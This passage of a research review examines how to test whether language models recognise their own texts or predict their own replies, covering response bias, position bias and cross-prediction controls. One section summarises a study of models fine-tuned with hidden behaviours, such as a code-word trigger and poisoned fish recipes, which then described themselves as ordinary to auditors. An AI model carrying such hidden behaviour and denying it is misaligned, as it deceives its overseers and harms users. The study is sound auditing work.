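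The second problem arises when a model never says "yes", because z(0) is minus infinity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* handles this with a log-linear correction, which in its usual form adds half a "yes" to each group's count and one text to each group's total. With 100 own texts and 900 others, a model that always says "no" then gets a d′ of 0.68, only because half a "yes" is a larger share of 100 texts than of 900. The match with the reluctant model's d′ is a coincidence. Using equal numbers of own and other texts avoids this artifact.

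### Comparing probabilities and confidence

The most direct remedy is to compare the probability a model gives to "yes" for its own texts and for others' texts, as Panickssery and colleagues did with GPT-4's summaries. This comparison works even if the probability never reaches 50%, which is an arbitrary cut-off. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), where models judged whether each of several choices was correct, the most accurate cut-off for "yes" was below 50% in six of nine combinations of model and dataset.

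Sampled answers can almost completely hide small differences in how likely a model is to say "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted a concept such as "death" or "music" into the internal activity of a Qwen model and asked it whether anyone had done so. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an insertion and 0.3% with one. By a standard formula, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 40,000 sampled answers in each condition. When the prompt explained how a model might detect an insertion, the probability of a correct "yes" rose to 39.9% while false alarms stayed below 1%, which shows that the model had the ability.

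The sampling temperature, which controls how often a model gives its less likely answers, can make this worse. *Know Thyself?* used 0.6 when collecting judgments. At that setting, a model that gives "yes" a 5% probability will answer "yes" only about 0.7% of the time.

This remedy requires token probabilities, which developers of closed models often do not provide. It also works poorly for models that reason before answering, because by the time they answer, the probability of "yes" mostly reflects the conclusion they have just written.

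More seriously, a text can make "yes" more probable for reasons unrelated to authorship. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar insertion experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. After correction for its usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect the strongest early insertions 97.3% of the time. But the same insertions made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount when the question was "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", so the apparent detection was a general push towards "yes". In an authorship study, researchers can check for this by following each text with an unrelated question whose answer is "no" and seeing whether "yes" becomes more likely there too.

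If probabilities are unavailable, researchers can ask the model to rate its confidence, for example from 0 to 100, and compare the ratings across texts. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this with four commercial models that judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages themselves. Across five prompts, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet their confidence ratings partly separated AI messages from human ones, with areas under the ROC curve of 53–73% for GPT-5.4 and 69–90% for Opus 4.6, depending on the prompt. The question was about AI writing in general, so this isn't evidence of self-knowledge, but a study that asks models whether they wrote a text could also miss an ability if it scored only their answers.

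A model's stated confidence is useful only if it varies with the evidence. If the model answers "5" for every text, the researcher has nothing to compare. Steyvers and colleagues, whose work Cacioli discusses, found that token probabilities distinguished a model's correct answers from its wrong ones better than its stated confidence did.

Graded scores can also reveal errors that reluctance cannot explain. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings gave areas under the ROC curve of 20–34%, so it usually rated human messages as more AI-like than AI messages. Reluctance could raise the threshold for a "yes", but that would reduce the number of "yes" answers without changing how the texts are ranked. An area reliably below 50% means that the model is responding to a real difference between the two kinds of message but treating it as a sign of the wrong source.

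Researchers can also try to move the threshold by telling the model how common its own texts are. St. Amand and colleagues told models that half of the texts were theirs. In Laubrock's experiments with open models, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% shifted the threshold in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI", while d′ changed by only 0.14 on average. In the other 24 comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both stated shares, so stating the share may not help with the most reluctant models.

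### Forcing a choice, and cancelling position bias

When a model has to say which of two texts it wrote, it cannot decline both. A general reluctance to claim texts applies equally to each, so it does not affect the choice. Researchers need only the final answers, and for a model without a position bias, the share of correct choices estimates the area under the ROC curve. Under the equal-spread assumption, the reluctant model that scored 89.6% on single texts would choose correctly about 69% of the time.

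Hahami and colleagues used a forced choice to avoid the push towards "yes". They inserted a concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked Llama 3.1 8B which sentence had the stronger insertion, and then swapped the strengths. The model was right up to 83% of the time, so it had at least part of the ability that their yes-or-no question had failed to isolate.

A model given a forced choice between two texts can still pick the one it thinks is better rather than the one it thinks it wrote. St. Amand and colleagues asked models which of two texts was better, using nearly the same prompts as in the recognition test. Differences in preference accounted for 61–89% of the variation in recognition scores, depending on the kind of text. A forced choice also does not show whether a model would claim a text without being told that one of the two was its own.

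It also introduces position bias. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position influences models acting as judges most when the two candidates are close in quality. In recognition tests, position may therefore decide the very pairs that researchers have matched carefully. Answer order can also affect yes-or-no questions and choices between two labels. One of Laubrock's models, the base version of OLMo 2, labeled 89% of the chat messages as AI when the prompt listed the two possible answers in one order, and 0% when it listed them in the other.

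Researchers who ask in both orders differ in how they combine the answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise picks a winner at random. This needs only final answers, but it loses any preference too weak to overcome the model's position bias. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders, as Panickssery and colleagues did, preserves such preferences. In one comparison in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), combining the two judgments before deciding rather than after raised a judge's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on one benchmark and from 57.5% to 78.1% on another. Neither method can recover a preference if the model responds to position alone.

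Trying every order of ten options is impractical, but it may not be necessary. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models choose a score from a list and found that about three random orderings gave most of the available improvement. Randomising the order of the names would have helped *Know Thyself?*, which does not mention shuffling them. The first four names in its printed prompt, three GPT models followed by Claude Sonnet 4, received nearly all the answers.

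Position is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In their written reasoning, the models often described GPT and Claude as top-tier and associated good writing with them. Two models in the 2026 authorship study also defaulted to OpenAI and Anthropic, even though that study gave them no list.

### Which failures could be reluctance

Reluctance could explain why DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed authorship. GPT-5 gave that reason itself in one case, writing that "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". The paper also allows that developers may have trained commercial models to suppress self-recognition. Some of the pattern may instead come from a general tendency to answer "No". *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" on ordinary yes-or-no questions in every model it tested, though in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability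 Operators* (2026) some models leaned strongly towards "yes".

Scoring may have added to the number of "no" answers. The researchers counted a reply as "yes" if it contained that word and limited replies to 50 tokens, so a refusal or a reply cut off before the answer presumably counted as "no".

The paper checked whether the models had misunderstood the task by telling them that one of the ten listed models had written each text. Results barely improved, which it takes as evidence of a fundamental limit. But the hint addresses uncertainty about the candidates, so a reluctant model would still be reluctant. The hint even gives the model a reason to say "no", since it suggests that any given text has about a one in ten chance of being its own.

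Reluctance can't explain the models that claimed too much. For these, readers can recover the hit and false-alarm rates from the accuracy A and the overall share of "yes" answers Y:

H = (A + Y − 0.9) / 0.2

F = (Y − A + 0.9) / 1.8

The lowest accuracy on the short texts was 47.9%. A model can score that low only by claiming about half of the others' texts, so this was almost certainly GLM-4.5. If it said "yes" to 50% of all the texts, it claimed about 40% of its own and 51% of the others'. These figures are rough, because an error of one percentage point in the overall "yes" rate changes the estimate for its own texts by five points. Still, GLM claimed a smaller share of its own texts than of the others' unless it said "yes" to more than 52.6% of all the texts. If so, it was ranking the texts in the wrong direction, which no threshold for saying "yes" can produce. GLM also called itself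 Claude in half of its answers to "Who are you?" and tended to judge authorship by quality, so it may have been claiming the texts it thought Claude would write.

The naming results are also hard to attribute to reluctance. A model that knew all ten styles but refused to name itself would still name the other nine authors correctly and score 90%, but the models scored about 10%. GPT-4.1 named itself as the author of every text, although it mostly said "no" when asked directly whether it had written them. It was willing to name itself, but its answers gave no sign that it could tell the texts apart.

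A strong preference for a few names can hide knowledge, as a preference for "no" can. A model might find "GLM" slightly more likely for GLM's texts and still answer "GPT-4.1" every time. Detecting this requires comparing the probability of each name across texts, but *Know Thyself?* collected only final answers. Some models also didn't recognise the names. GPT-5 rejected "gpt-5" as not real on the grounds that OpenAI had not released it yet. The naming task therefore shows that these models could not connect styles with names when asked, but a model that fails it may still be able to recognise its own texts.

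The published figures don't show whether the four models that almost never said "yes" were reluctant to claim their own texts or unable to recognize them. Each model judged 100 of its own texts at each length, so its hit rates rest on a handful of "yes" answers at most, too few for a useful estimate of d′.

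## Asking for a prediction instead of recognition

Researchers can also test self-knowledge without showing the model a finished text, by asking it to predict its own answer to a prompt. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, built a large experiment on this self-prediction framing. One of their questions works like this:

1. The researcher picks a prompt, here "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", and a property of the reply that is easy to check, here its second character.
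2. In a fresh session, the researcher quotes the prompt and asks what the second character of the model's response would be.
3. In another session, the researcher gives the model the prompt on its own. Suppose it replies "Togo".
4. The prediction was correct if it was "o".

Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the reply because a model asked for the whole reply could ignore the hypothetical and simply answer the quoted prompt. They also did not let the model write anything before its prediction, so it had to settle on a reply and work out the property internally. A model that first wrote "Togo" would only have to read off the second letter.

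Asking for a prediction avoids several problems with recognition tests. The model has no texts to compare, so it can't pick the better one or the first one, and it doesn't have to claim authorship. But it has to accept a hypothetical question about itself, and many models won't. Before any special training, the models in Binder and colleagues' experiment refused about half of the hypothetical questions, with replies such as "I am not capable of predicting what I would have said". The experimenters counted refusals as wrong answers. A model that refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the others right would score 30%, so reluctance can hide an ability on this test too.

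Prediction also requires a different skill from recognition. A model can recognise its own text by noticing something familiar about it, but to predict a reply it has to work out what it would say.

### Why beating chance is not enough

A model can predict its own answers well without much self-knowledge. If it completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, it can score 80% by always predicting "even". Binder and colleagues therefore compared each score with what the model would get by always predicting its most common answer to that type of question.

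Beating that baseline shows that the model takes the specific prompt into account, but it may be able to predict its answer from the prompt alone, without self-knowledge. If the question is what the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 would be, nearly any model can predict "6" because it can multiply 9 by 4.

Asking a model to judge text it has already written can easily mislead, as a dispute about sampling temperature shows. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) had Gemini write a short text and then judge whether its temperature setting was high or low. They counted accurate answers as introspection in a "lightweight" sense. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than another model did from the same text. According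 to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model told to write a "factual" sentence generally reported a low temperature, whatever the setting was. Anyone could have made the same guess from reading the sentence.

In the cross-prediction control, a second model predicts the first model's behavior. If it predicts that behavior as well as the first model does, the first model's success doesn't require self-knowledge. For a fair comparison, the second model needs as much information about the first as the first got from its own training.

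Binder and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama 70B and GPT-4o to predict Llama's behaviour. They first trained Llama on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, with correct answers taken from its own behaviour. This training changed Llama's behaviour slightly, so they recorded how the trained version behaved and trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about that version. Then they tested how well both models predicted Llama's behaviour on new kinds of prompt. They also reversed the roles, because one model might be better at prediction in general. If each model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

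### How well the models predicted themselves

The training questions used six kinds of prompt, including unfinished Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries, and business decisions where profit conflicted with fairness. The test questions used six other kinds, such as lists of animals, story openings, and exam questions from MMLU. The models had to predict the first few characters or words of a reply, whether it began with a vowel, whether a number was even, whether a choice matched a described attitude such as wealth-seeking, or whether the answer was among certain options.

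Before training, the models did about as well as always naming the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. The cross-trained models did worse, with GPT-4o predicting Llama at 31.8% accuracy and Llama predicting GPT-4o at 36.6%. GPT-4 also had a clear advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points and disappeared on the kinds of prompt used in training.

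More training data did not close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Telling GPT-4o that it was predicting another model also made little difference. Replacing "you" with "another model" in questions about GPT-4 raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 34.9% to 35.7%, compared with 48.6% when GPT-4 predicted itself.

The models also learned how likely their alternative answers were, although their training examples gave only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A well-calibrated prediction of the second character would give "a" 70% and "e" 30%. On this task, Llama's predicted probabilities were off by 8.7 points on average after self-prediction training, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 for the cross-trained model. For Llama's ethical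 choices, however, the cross-trained model was better calibrated than Llama itself.

A model may beat its rival because it had already memorised facts about its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues think this unlikely because the models predicted themselves poorly before training. But refusals counted as errors, so the low scores don't show how much the models knew.

A further experiment is better evidence against memorisation. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no hypothetical questions. On new prompts where the training had changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model relying on memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

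GPT-4 showed the same pattern, but the results for GPT-3.5 and Llama were weaker. When Llama was asked whether the answer would be among certain options, its predictions still matched its old behaviour about 70% of the time. Fine-tuning on more of Claude's replies also made models lose the ability to predict their own behaviour.

### Where self-prediction fails

Accuracy fell quickly for anything beyond the start of a reply. After training, GPT-4o predicted the first word 62% of the time, the second word 15% and the third word 9%. Most models could not beat the baseline when predicting the length of their reply, the name of their story's main character, or whether their film review would be positive.

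Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict themselves by simulation. When a model is asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", its earlier layers might compute the continuation "Fuji", and its later layers the character "u". This would explain why self-prediction fails for long replies. A model normally writes a story one word at a time, with each word depending on the ones before it. To predict what it would call the main character, it would have to do all of that internally before writing anything.

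The models also failed on some questions with short answers. They had to predict whether a biased prompt would sway them, whether they would change their answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", and whether they would answer a factual question correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 47% and 55% on all three, with or without self-prediction training. The paper's preprint, *Looking Inward* (2024), also reports that a model predicted its own sycophancy, or tendency to go along with the user, no better than other models did. This seriously limits what anyone can learn about a model's biases by asking it.

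Training a model to predict itself did little to improve other kinds of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, GPT-4o trained on self-prediction scored 0.48, and a version trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. The self-prediction model's score rose clearly on only one task, predicting its own next tokens, which is close to what it was trained to do. The dataset also contains the "groups" and "who" recognition tasks, but the overall score does not show whether performance on those changed.

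### Is the advantage really self-knowledge?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that cross-prediction is too weak a control. Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data and behavior, and these differences might make each model better at predicting itself without any introspection. A better comparison would be a model almost identical to the target.

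The researchers tested 21 open models without fine-tuning them. These included versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. As in Hu and Frank's study of grammar, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and separately asked it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

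A model's answers correlated with its own probabilities no more strongly than with those of related models, and only about 0.03 more strongly than with those of unrelated ones. Even within a single model, the correlation never exceeded 0.25. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood them. In a second experiment, the models judged which of two words better continued a text. The results were similar, even for nonsense sentences that had no correct answer.

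Song and colleagues also controlled statistically for how similar two models' probabilities were, and found that being the same model gave no further advantage. But this is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that model A's answers correlate with its own probabilities at r, and that whatever else affects its answers has nothing to do with model B. Then

correlation(A's answers, B's probabilities) = r × s

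where s is the correlation between the two models' probabilities. If r is 0.8, A's answers correlate at 0.8 with its own probabilities, at 0.76 with those of a near-twin (s = 0.95), and at 0.4 with those of a distant model (s = 0.5). These points all lie on one straight line, so the analysis would put the whole pattern down to similarity, even though A's answers track its own probabilities closely. The low correlations within each model are better evidence that models were not consulting their probabilities.

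A model can answer "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" from what it has learned about grammar. A self-prediction question would be which sentence the model is more likely to write. The results are a good reason for linguists not to treat a model's grammar judgments as a measure of its probabilities, but they are weaker evidence about whether a model can predict itself when asked to.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better, and point out that Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by the same three researchers and Harvey Lederman, cites the Binder results as evidence of privileged self-access in larger, fine-tuned models. The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour also partly answers the objection about similarity. The original and changed versions of GPT-4o were much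 more alike than GPT-4o and Llama, but the changed version's predictions still fitted its own behaviour better than the original's.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states that the input alone does not reveal. It also requires "second-order" computation, in which the model represents its own states as states instead of merely using them.

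Singh and colleagues also examine other tests of introspection that do not meet this standard. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the input words did as well or better, so the test did not require privileged access. In another, based on Lindsey's, models had to say whether someone had tampered with their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left that activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported tampering in this condition too, so they may have detected only that something was odd.

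Singh and colleagues accept that the self-prediction results show privileged access, but not that they show second-order computation. A model asked for the second letter of its reply could simulate the reply and read off the letter, which need not involve representing anything about its own states. Similarly, a person asked which country they would name can just think of one. The distinction hardly matters if self-knowledge only means having usable information about oneself, but it matters much more to a researcher who wants a model to report on its motives, because the researcher can't check those by running a prompt.

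Their other objection is that fine-tuning may create an ability instead of revealing one. The same problem arose when Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries. The cross-prediction control helps because GPT-4o received equivalent training about Llama but still predicted Llama's behaviour much less well than Llama did. Llama therefore had some information that made its own behaviour easier for it to learn. But it may not have been able to use that information before training, so its earlier failures were not necessarily elicitation failures.

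### Asking about behaviour in general

Each question so far is about one specific prompt. Researchers can also ask a model to describe its tendencies, which is harder in one respect because the model has to work out which situations matter.

Plunkett and colleagues showed that this can work, in an experiment that Singh and colleagues call the most carefully controlled positive result of this kind. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between products, such as condos or refrigerators, on behalf of 100 imaginary people. They randomly set how much each person cared about each product feature, and never told the models these values. The models' reports of how heavily they had weighed each feature correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models that had not been trained on the choices gave answers essentially unrelated to those weights, so the trained models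 could not have guessed the weights from common sense. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, including for kinds of product that this training did not cover.

Models do much worse at describing behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, studied versions of Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours. One version replied in French whenever a code word appeared in the prompt, and another added poisonous ingredients to some fish recipes. When the researchers asked questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?", the models tended to describe themselves as ordinary helpful assistants. An auditor who already knew the code word could ask the model how it would respond to that word, but could just as easily put the word in a prompt and observe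 the response.

Kutsyk and Zieliński use "task-specific" to describe a small add-on network, called an adapter, which they trained separately for each model. They did not make the questions any more specific. They averaged the difference between the model's internal activity on its fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary prompts to get a "behaviour direction", a pattern of activity associated with the hidden behaviour. They then trained the adapter to keep that pattern active while the model answered general questions about itself. Another training term kept the model from performing the behaviour, for example by answering in French, instead of describing it.

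They compared this with Introspection Adapters, an earlier method that trains one general adapter on many models with known behaviours and then applies it to new ones. They tested both methods on 100 questions about each of eight models, with five attempts at each question. One model was a control with no hidden behaviour, and the correct answer for it was that it tends to give thorough replies.

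| | Adapter trained for each model | One general adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one correct description in five attempts | 66% | 39% |
| Answers that described a distinctive but wrong behaviour | 29% | 59% |

Results vary widely between the models behind these averages. The general adapter identified the behaviour on every question for a model that inserted French phrases, but on none for the model that switched to French entirely, where nearly every answer reported a behaviour that model didn't have. Even with the task-specific adapter, more than a quarter of answers include a wrong behaviour, which is a problem for an auditor who doesn't know the right one.

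The correct descriptions might not show that the models knew about their hidden behaviours, because the adapter might have learned to repeat what was in the fine-tuning data, from which the behaviour direction came. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five stages of the French-switching model's training. At most 8% of questions produced a correct description before the model had properly learned to switch languages, and more than half did afterwards. So the reports depended on what the model had learned, and the necessary information was somewhere in the network.

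But the researchers had to find that information themselves and train the adapter to activate it. A model that needs a new component before it can answer may not have been able to use the information on its own, so the results do not establish that the original models' answers were elicitation failures. Getting the answer by improving the question would have been stronger evidence of that.

### Passing one framing and failing the other

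If a model predicts itself well but fails a recognition test, its predictions do not show that it knows its own writing and that the recognition question was at fault. A model can predict that it will answer "Togo" without knowing how other models answer, but to pick its own text out of two, it has to know at least one difference between its writing and the other model's. The successful predictions also concern only the first word or two of a reply, and a model can get those right without knowing what a page of its prose is like.

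The argument for an elicitation failure is stronger when both tests depend on the same fact. Suppose a model correctly predicts that its summary of an article would begin with the place. It is then shown its own summary, which begins with the place, and a rival's, which begins with the person, and it picks the rival's as its own. The model had relevant information and did not use it. But it may lack the information that the rival tends to begin with the person, which would make the openings weaker evidence of which summary is its own. A fair comparison of the two framings uses the same articles and tests the same properties in both.

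The opposite pattern, recognition without prediction, should also be common. A model may recognise its own finished text as familiar, or assign each word a high probability, and still be unable to predict it. Similarly, people can recognise a recording of their own voice without being able to describe it. A researcher who asked only for predictions would miss the model's ability to recognise its text. But the model may also have passed the recognition test by choosing the better text, so passing does not show that its failed predictions were elicitation failures.

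A model probably has usable information about itself if it passes both a prediction test with a cross-prediction control and a recognition test with texts of equal quality. But passing each test supports a different claim, because the model may have used different information for each.

If a model fails both the recognition test and the prediction test, the failures may well have a common cause, which would make them weaker evidence against self-knowledge than two independent failures. For instance, a model trained to avoid claims about itself may deny having written a text and also refuse to predict what it would write. In the earlier invented example, one failed test lowered the probability of self-knowledge from 50% to 39%. A second, independent failure on an equally weak test would lower it to about 29%, assuming that both tests require the same knowledge. But if the model's reluctance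 makes the two tests fail together every time, the estimate stays at 39%.

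## Comparing framings on equal terms

When a model fails one test of self-knowledge and passes another, the tests usually differ in more than the question. Lindsey notes that Panickssery and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues used different prompts, but their texts, competing sources and scoring also differed, so their conflicting results can't show how much the prompts mattered. To measure the effect of a framing, a researcher has to keep everything else the same.

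### One pair of texts, five questions

A matched comparison could run like this:

1. Have the model answer a set of writing prompts under its normal settings, each in a fresh session. Collect answers to the same prompts from a rival, preferably a closely related model whose answers are similar in length and quality.
2. Build one template that shows the writing prompt, the two answers labelled A and B, a question, and an instruction to reply with one letter. The question comes after the texts, so that everything before it is identical word for word.
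3. Ask every question about every pair, in both orders, each time in a new session. Either allow written reasoning for all the questions or forbid it for all of them.
4. Average the probability that the model gives to its own text across the two orders, and count the pair as right if the average is above 50%.
5. Treat refusals and malformed replies the same way for every question, and record how many each question produced.

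Only the question then varies:

- Which of these did you write?
- Which of these would you write?
- Which of these would a capable AI assistant write?
- Which of these did [the model's name] write?
- Which of these is better?

For every question, the model's own text counts as the right answer. A score above 50% on "Which of these is better?" only means that the model prefers its own text. It could get the same score on the other questions by picking the text it prefers.

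| Contrast | What changes | What a gap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "did you" and "would you" | A claim about the past becomes a hypothetical | The model is reluctant to claim authorship, or takes the question to be about memory |
| "would you" and "would a capable AI assistant" | Only the subject | The model uses information about itself beyond what it believes about assistants |
| "did you" and "did [name]" | Only the subject | The model connects its style with its name but not with "you", or the reverse |
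| "did you" and "is better" | Authorship becomes quality | The model isn't simply picking the text it likes |

"Did you" and "would a capable AI assistant" differ in both verb and subject, so comparing them directly doesn't show which change affected the answers. The word "capable" may also lead the model to pick the better text. This probably happened if the generic question and the quality question get the same answers on nearly every pair.

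The question that names the model is hard to interpret when the model is new, because its training data contain little or nothing written under that name. However, a sibling model can answer the same question, which provides a cross-prediction control.

Matching the framings makes the prediction question a weaker test of prediction. In the experiments by Binder and colleagues, models predicted a reply that they could not see. Here the model sees both texts, so it can inspect them instead of working out what it would say, and being good at foreseeing its own first word may help it little. A researcher interested in that ability can also ask, before showing any text, whether the model's summary would open with the place or the person. That result should be reported separately, alongside the matched comparison, because the answer format is different.

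"Which would you write?" might also get better results than "Which did you write?" only because of its exact wording, not its framing, so it is safer to write several versions of each question before collecting any answers. Testing many versions makes it more likely that one will appear to work by chance, so the analysis needs a correction for multiple comparisons.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a researcher asks a model the first three questions about 400 pairs of texts, each pair from a different writing prompt. The model is right on 212 pairs (53%) when asked which text it wrote, 264 (66%) when asked which it would write, and 258 (64.5%) when asked which a capable AI assistant would write.

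Because every question concerns the same pairs, the researcher can look at where the answers differ. A pair that the model gets right under both questions, or wrong under both, gives no information about which question works better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the discordant pairs, where one question succeeded and the other failed. If two questions work equally well, the discordant pairs should split about evenly. With *b* pairs on one side and *c* on the other, the statistic is

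(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and chance alone pushes it above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

| Comparison | Both right | Only the first right | Only the second right | Both wrong | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, then self-prediction | 154 | 58 | 110 | 78 | 16.1 |
| Self-prediction, then generic assistant | 218 | 46 | 40 | 96 | 0.42 |

Taken alone, the first comparison looks like a clear elicitation failure, in which the model could identify its own writing but the recognition question didn't reveal it. Random guessing would give a score at least as far from 200 as the recognition score about a quarter of the time, so the model shows no ability on that question alone. Asking for a prediction raises the score by 13 points, and chance would produce a statistic that large in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments.

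The generic question weakens that conclusion because it does almost as well as the self-prediction question, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. The new framing helped, and the model can evidently tell many of these texts apart in this format. But the gain may not depend on self-knowledge, because the model could have achieved it by knowing how AI assistants tend to write.

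These numbers also don't rule out a modest contribution from self-knowledge. The difference between the two questions is 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +6. Treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of pairs would have widened the interval to between −5 and +8. Even with the pairing, reliably detecting a true difference of 1.5 points would take around 7,500 pairs. Choosing harder rivals would be more practical. If the other text also comes from a capable assistant with similar habits, knowing how assistants write will not help much, and the generic score should fall towards 50%. Any remaining success on the "you" question would then be easier to see.

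The two scores might also match because the generic question draws on self-knowledge. A model asked what a capable AI assistant would write might consider what it would write itself, much as a person asked what "most people" would do may consult their own preferences. Researchers can check this by asking other models of similar ability the generic question. If those models also choose the target's texts about 64% of the time, general knowledge is enough to produce that score. If they do no better than chance, the target was probably using something the others lack.

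*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real results. It compares questions about the model with questions about a generic subject, and scores how well the answers track the model's behaviour on nine measures, including sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). A score of zero means no relation. When the questions were abstract, self-reports averaged 0.04 and generic reports 0.16. When the questions included the test items word for word, the averages rose to 0.24 and 0.28. The generic question did better on five of the nine measures, worse on three and tied on one. Making the questions concrete therefore helped a good deal, but asking the model about itself did not help on average.

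### The nearest published comparisons

No published study appears to test a model on both recognition and self-prediction using the same items, though a short search could have missed one.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to comparing framings on equal terms. Its benchmark includes a self-prediction task, in which a model has to name a given word of its future reply without reasoning first. In another, the model sees one of its own replies and has to say which of five similarly worded questions produced it. Llama 3.3 70B did better than Grok 4.1 Fast on the first task, 60.4% to 57.0%, and much worse on the second, 42.2% to 60.7%. But the two tasks use separate items, and neither requires the model to say who wrote a text, so the change in ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the question.

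The same benchmark compares framings on shared items in one experiment. The experimenters gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and recorded what it chose after reasoning. They also had it answer without reasoning, asking it either to choose or to predict what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions matched the choices made after reasoning much more closely than the immediate choices did. Naphade and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour.

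A generic-subject control, such as asking what a thoughtful adviser would decide, would help here, because asking for a prediction may simply make the model consider the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this explanation. The model spread its attention more widely over the text under the prediction prompt, and they conjecture that this produces a broader analysis of the dilemma. If the adviser prompt worked equally well, the improvement would not come from asking the model about itself.

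Published evidence is better for comparing recognition with quality, because Davidson and colleagues and St. Amand and colleagues each used nearly the same wording to ask about preference and authorship.

### How far framing moves other tests

Framing also affects results on self-knowledge tests unrelated to authorship, sometimes by a lot. How to interpret a large effect depends on what the new version of the test changed.

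*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) introduces a text game about who knows what. Characters, including the model's own, enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers. The model then learns who will have to name the contents of one container, and it can ask a character for information, tell a character something, or pass. It loses half a point for asking or telling. In the self-knowledge task, the model itself has to give the answer. If it left the room while others stayed, they may have changed the contents, so it should ask its teammate. If it saw the final placement, it should pass.

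Without written reasoning, models made the right choice 53.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Ackerman then changed one thing at a time:

| Version | What changed | Self-knowledge | Teammate's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 53.2% | 89.3% |
| Information made explicit | A list of what each player knows replaced the story | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Verbal report | A one-word question about knowledge replaced the choice of action | 61.5% | 95.0% |

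Scores rose to 91.9% in the explicit version, which told the models what they had been failing to work out. The rise shows that they understood the rules and could act on a fact about their own ignorance once they had it. It doesn't establish an elicitation failure, because the models may not have already worked out that fact from the story. Scores stayed low in the verbal version, which removed the need to turn knowledge into a move. Together, the two variants suggest that the models struggled to track what their own character had seen. This kind of self-knowledge concerns a role in a story, so it differs from knowing one's own writing.

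Letting the models reason in writing also made a large difference, and some then matched the human players. Ackerman found that models did worse when they referred to themselves as "you" in this reasoning and better when they used "I", up to a point. Very heavy use of "I" went with traces in which the model repeatedly insisted that it knew the answer. These are only correlations, because nobody varied the pronoun in the prompt, and a model that is already confused may just copy the game's "you". A test of whether the pronoun matters would need to tell the same stories in both the first and second person.

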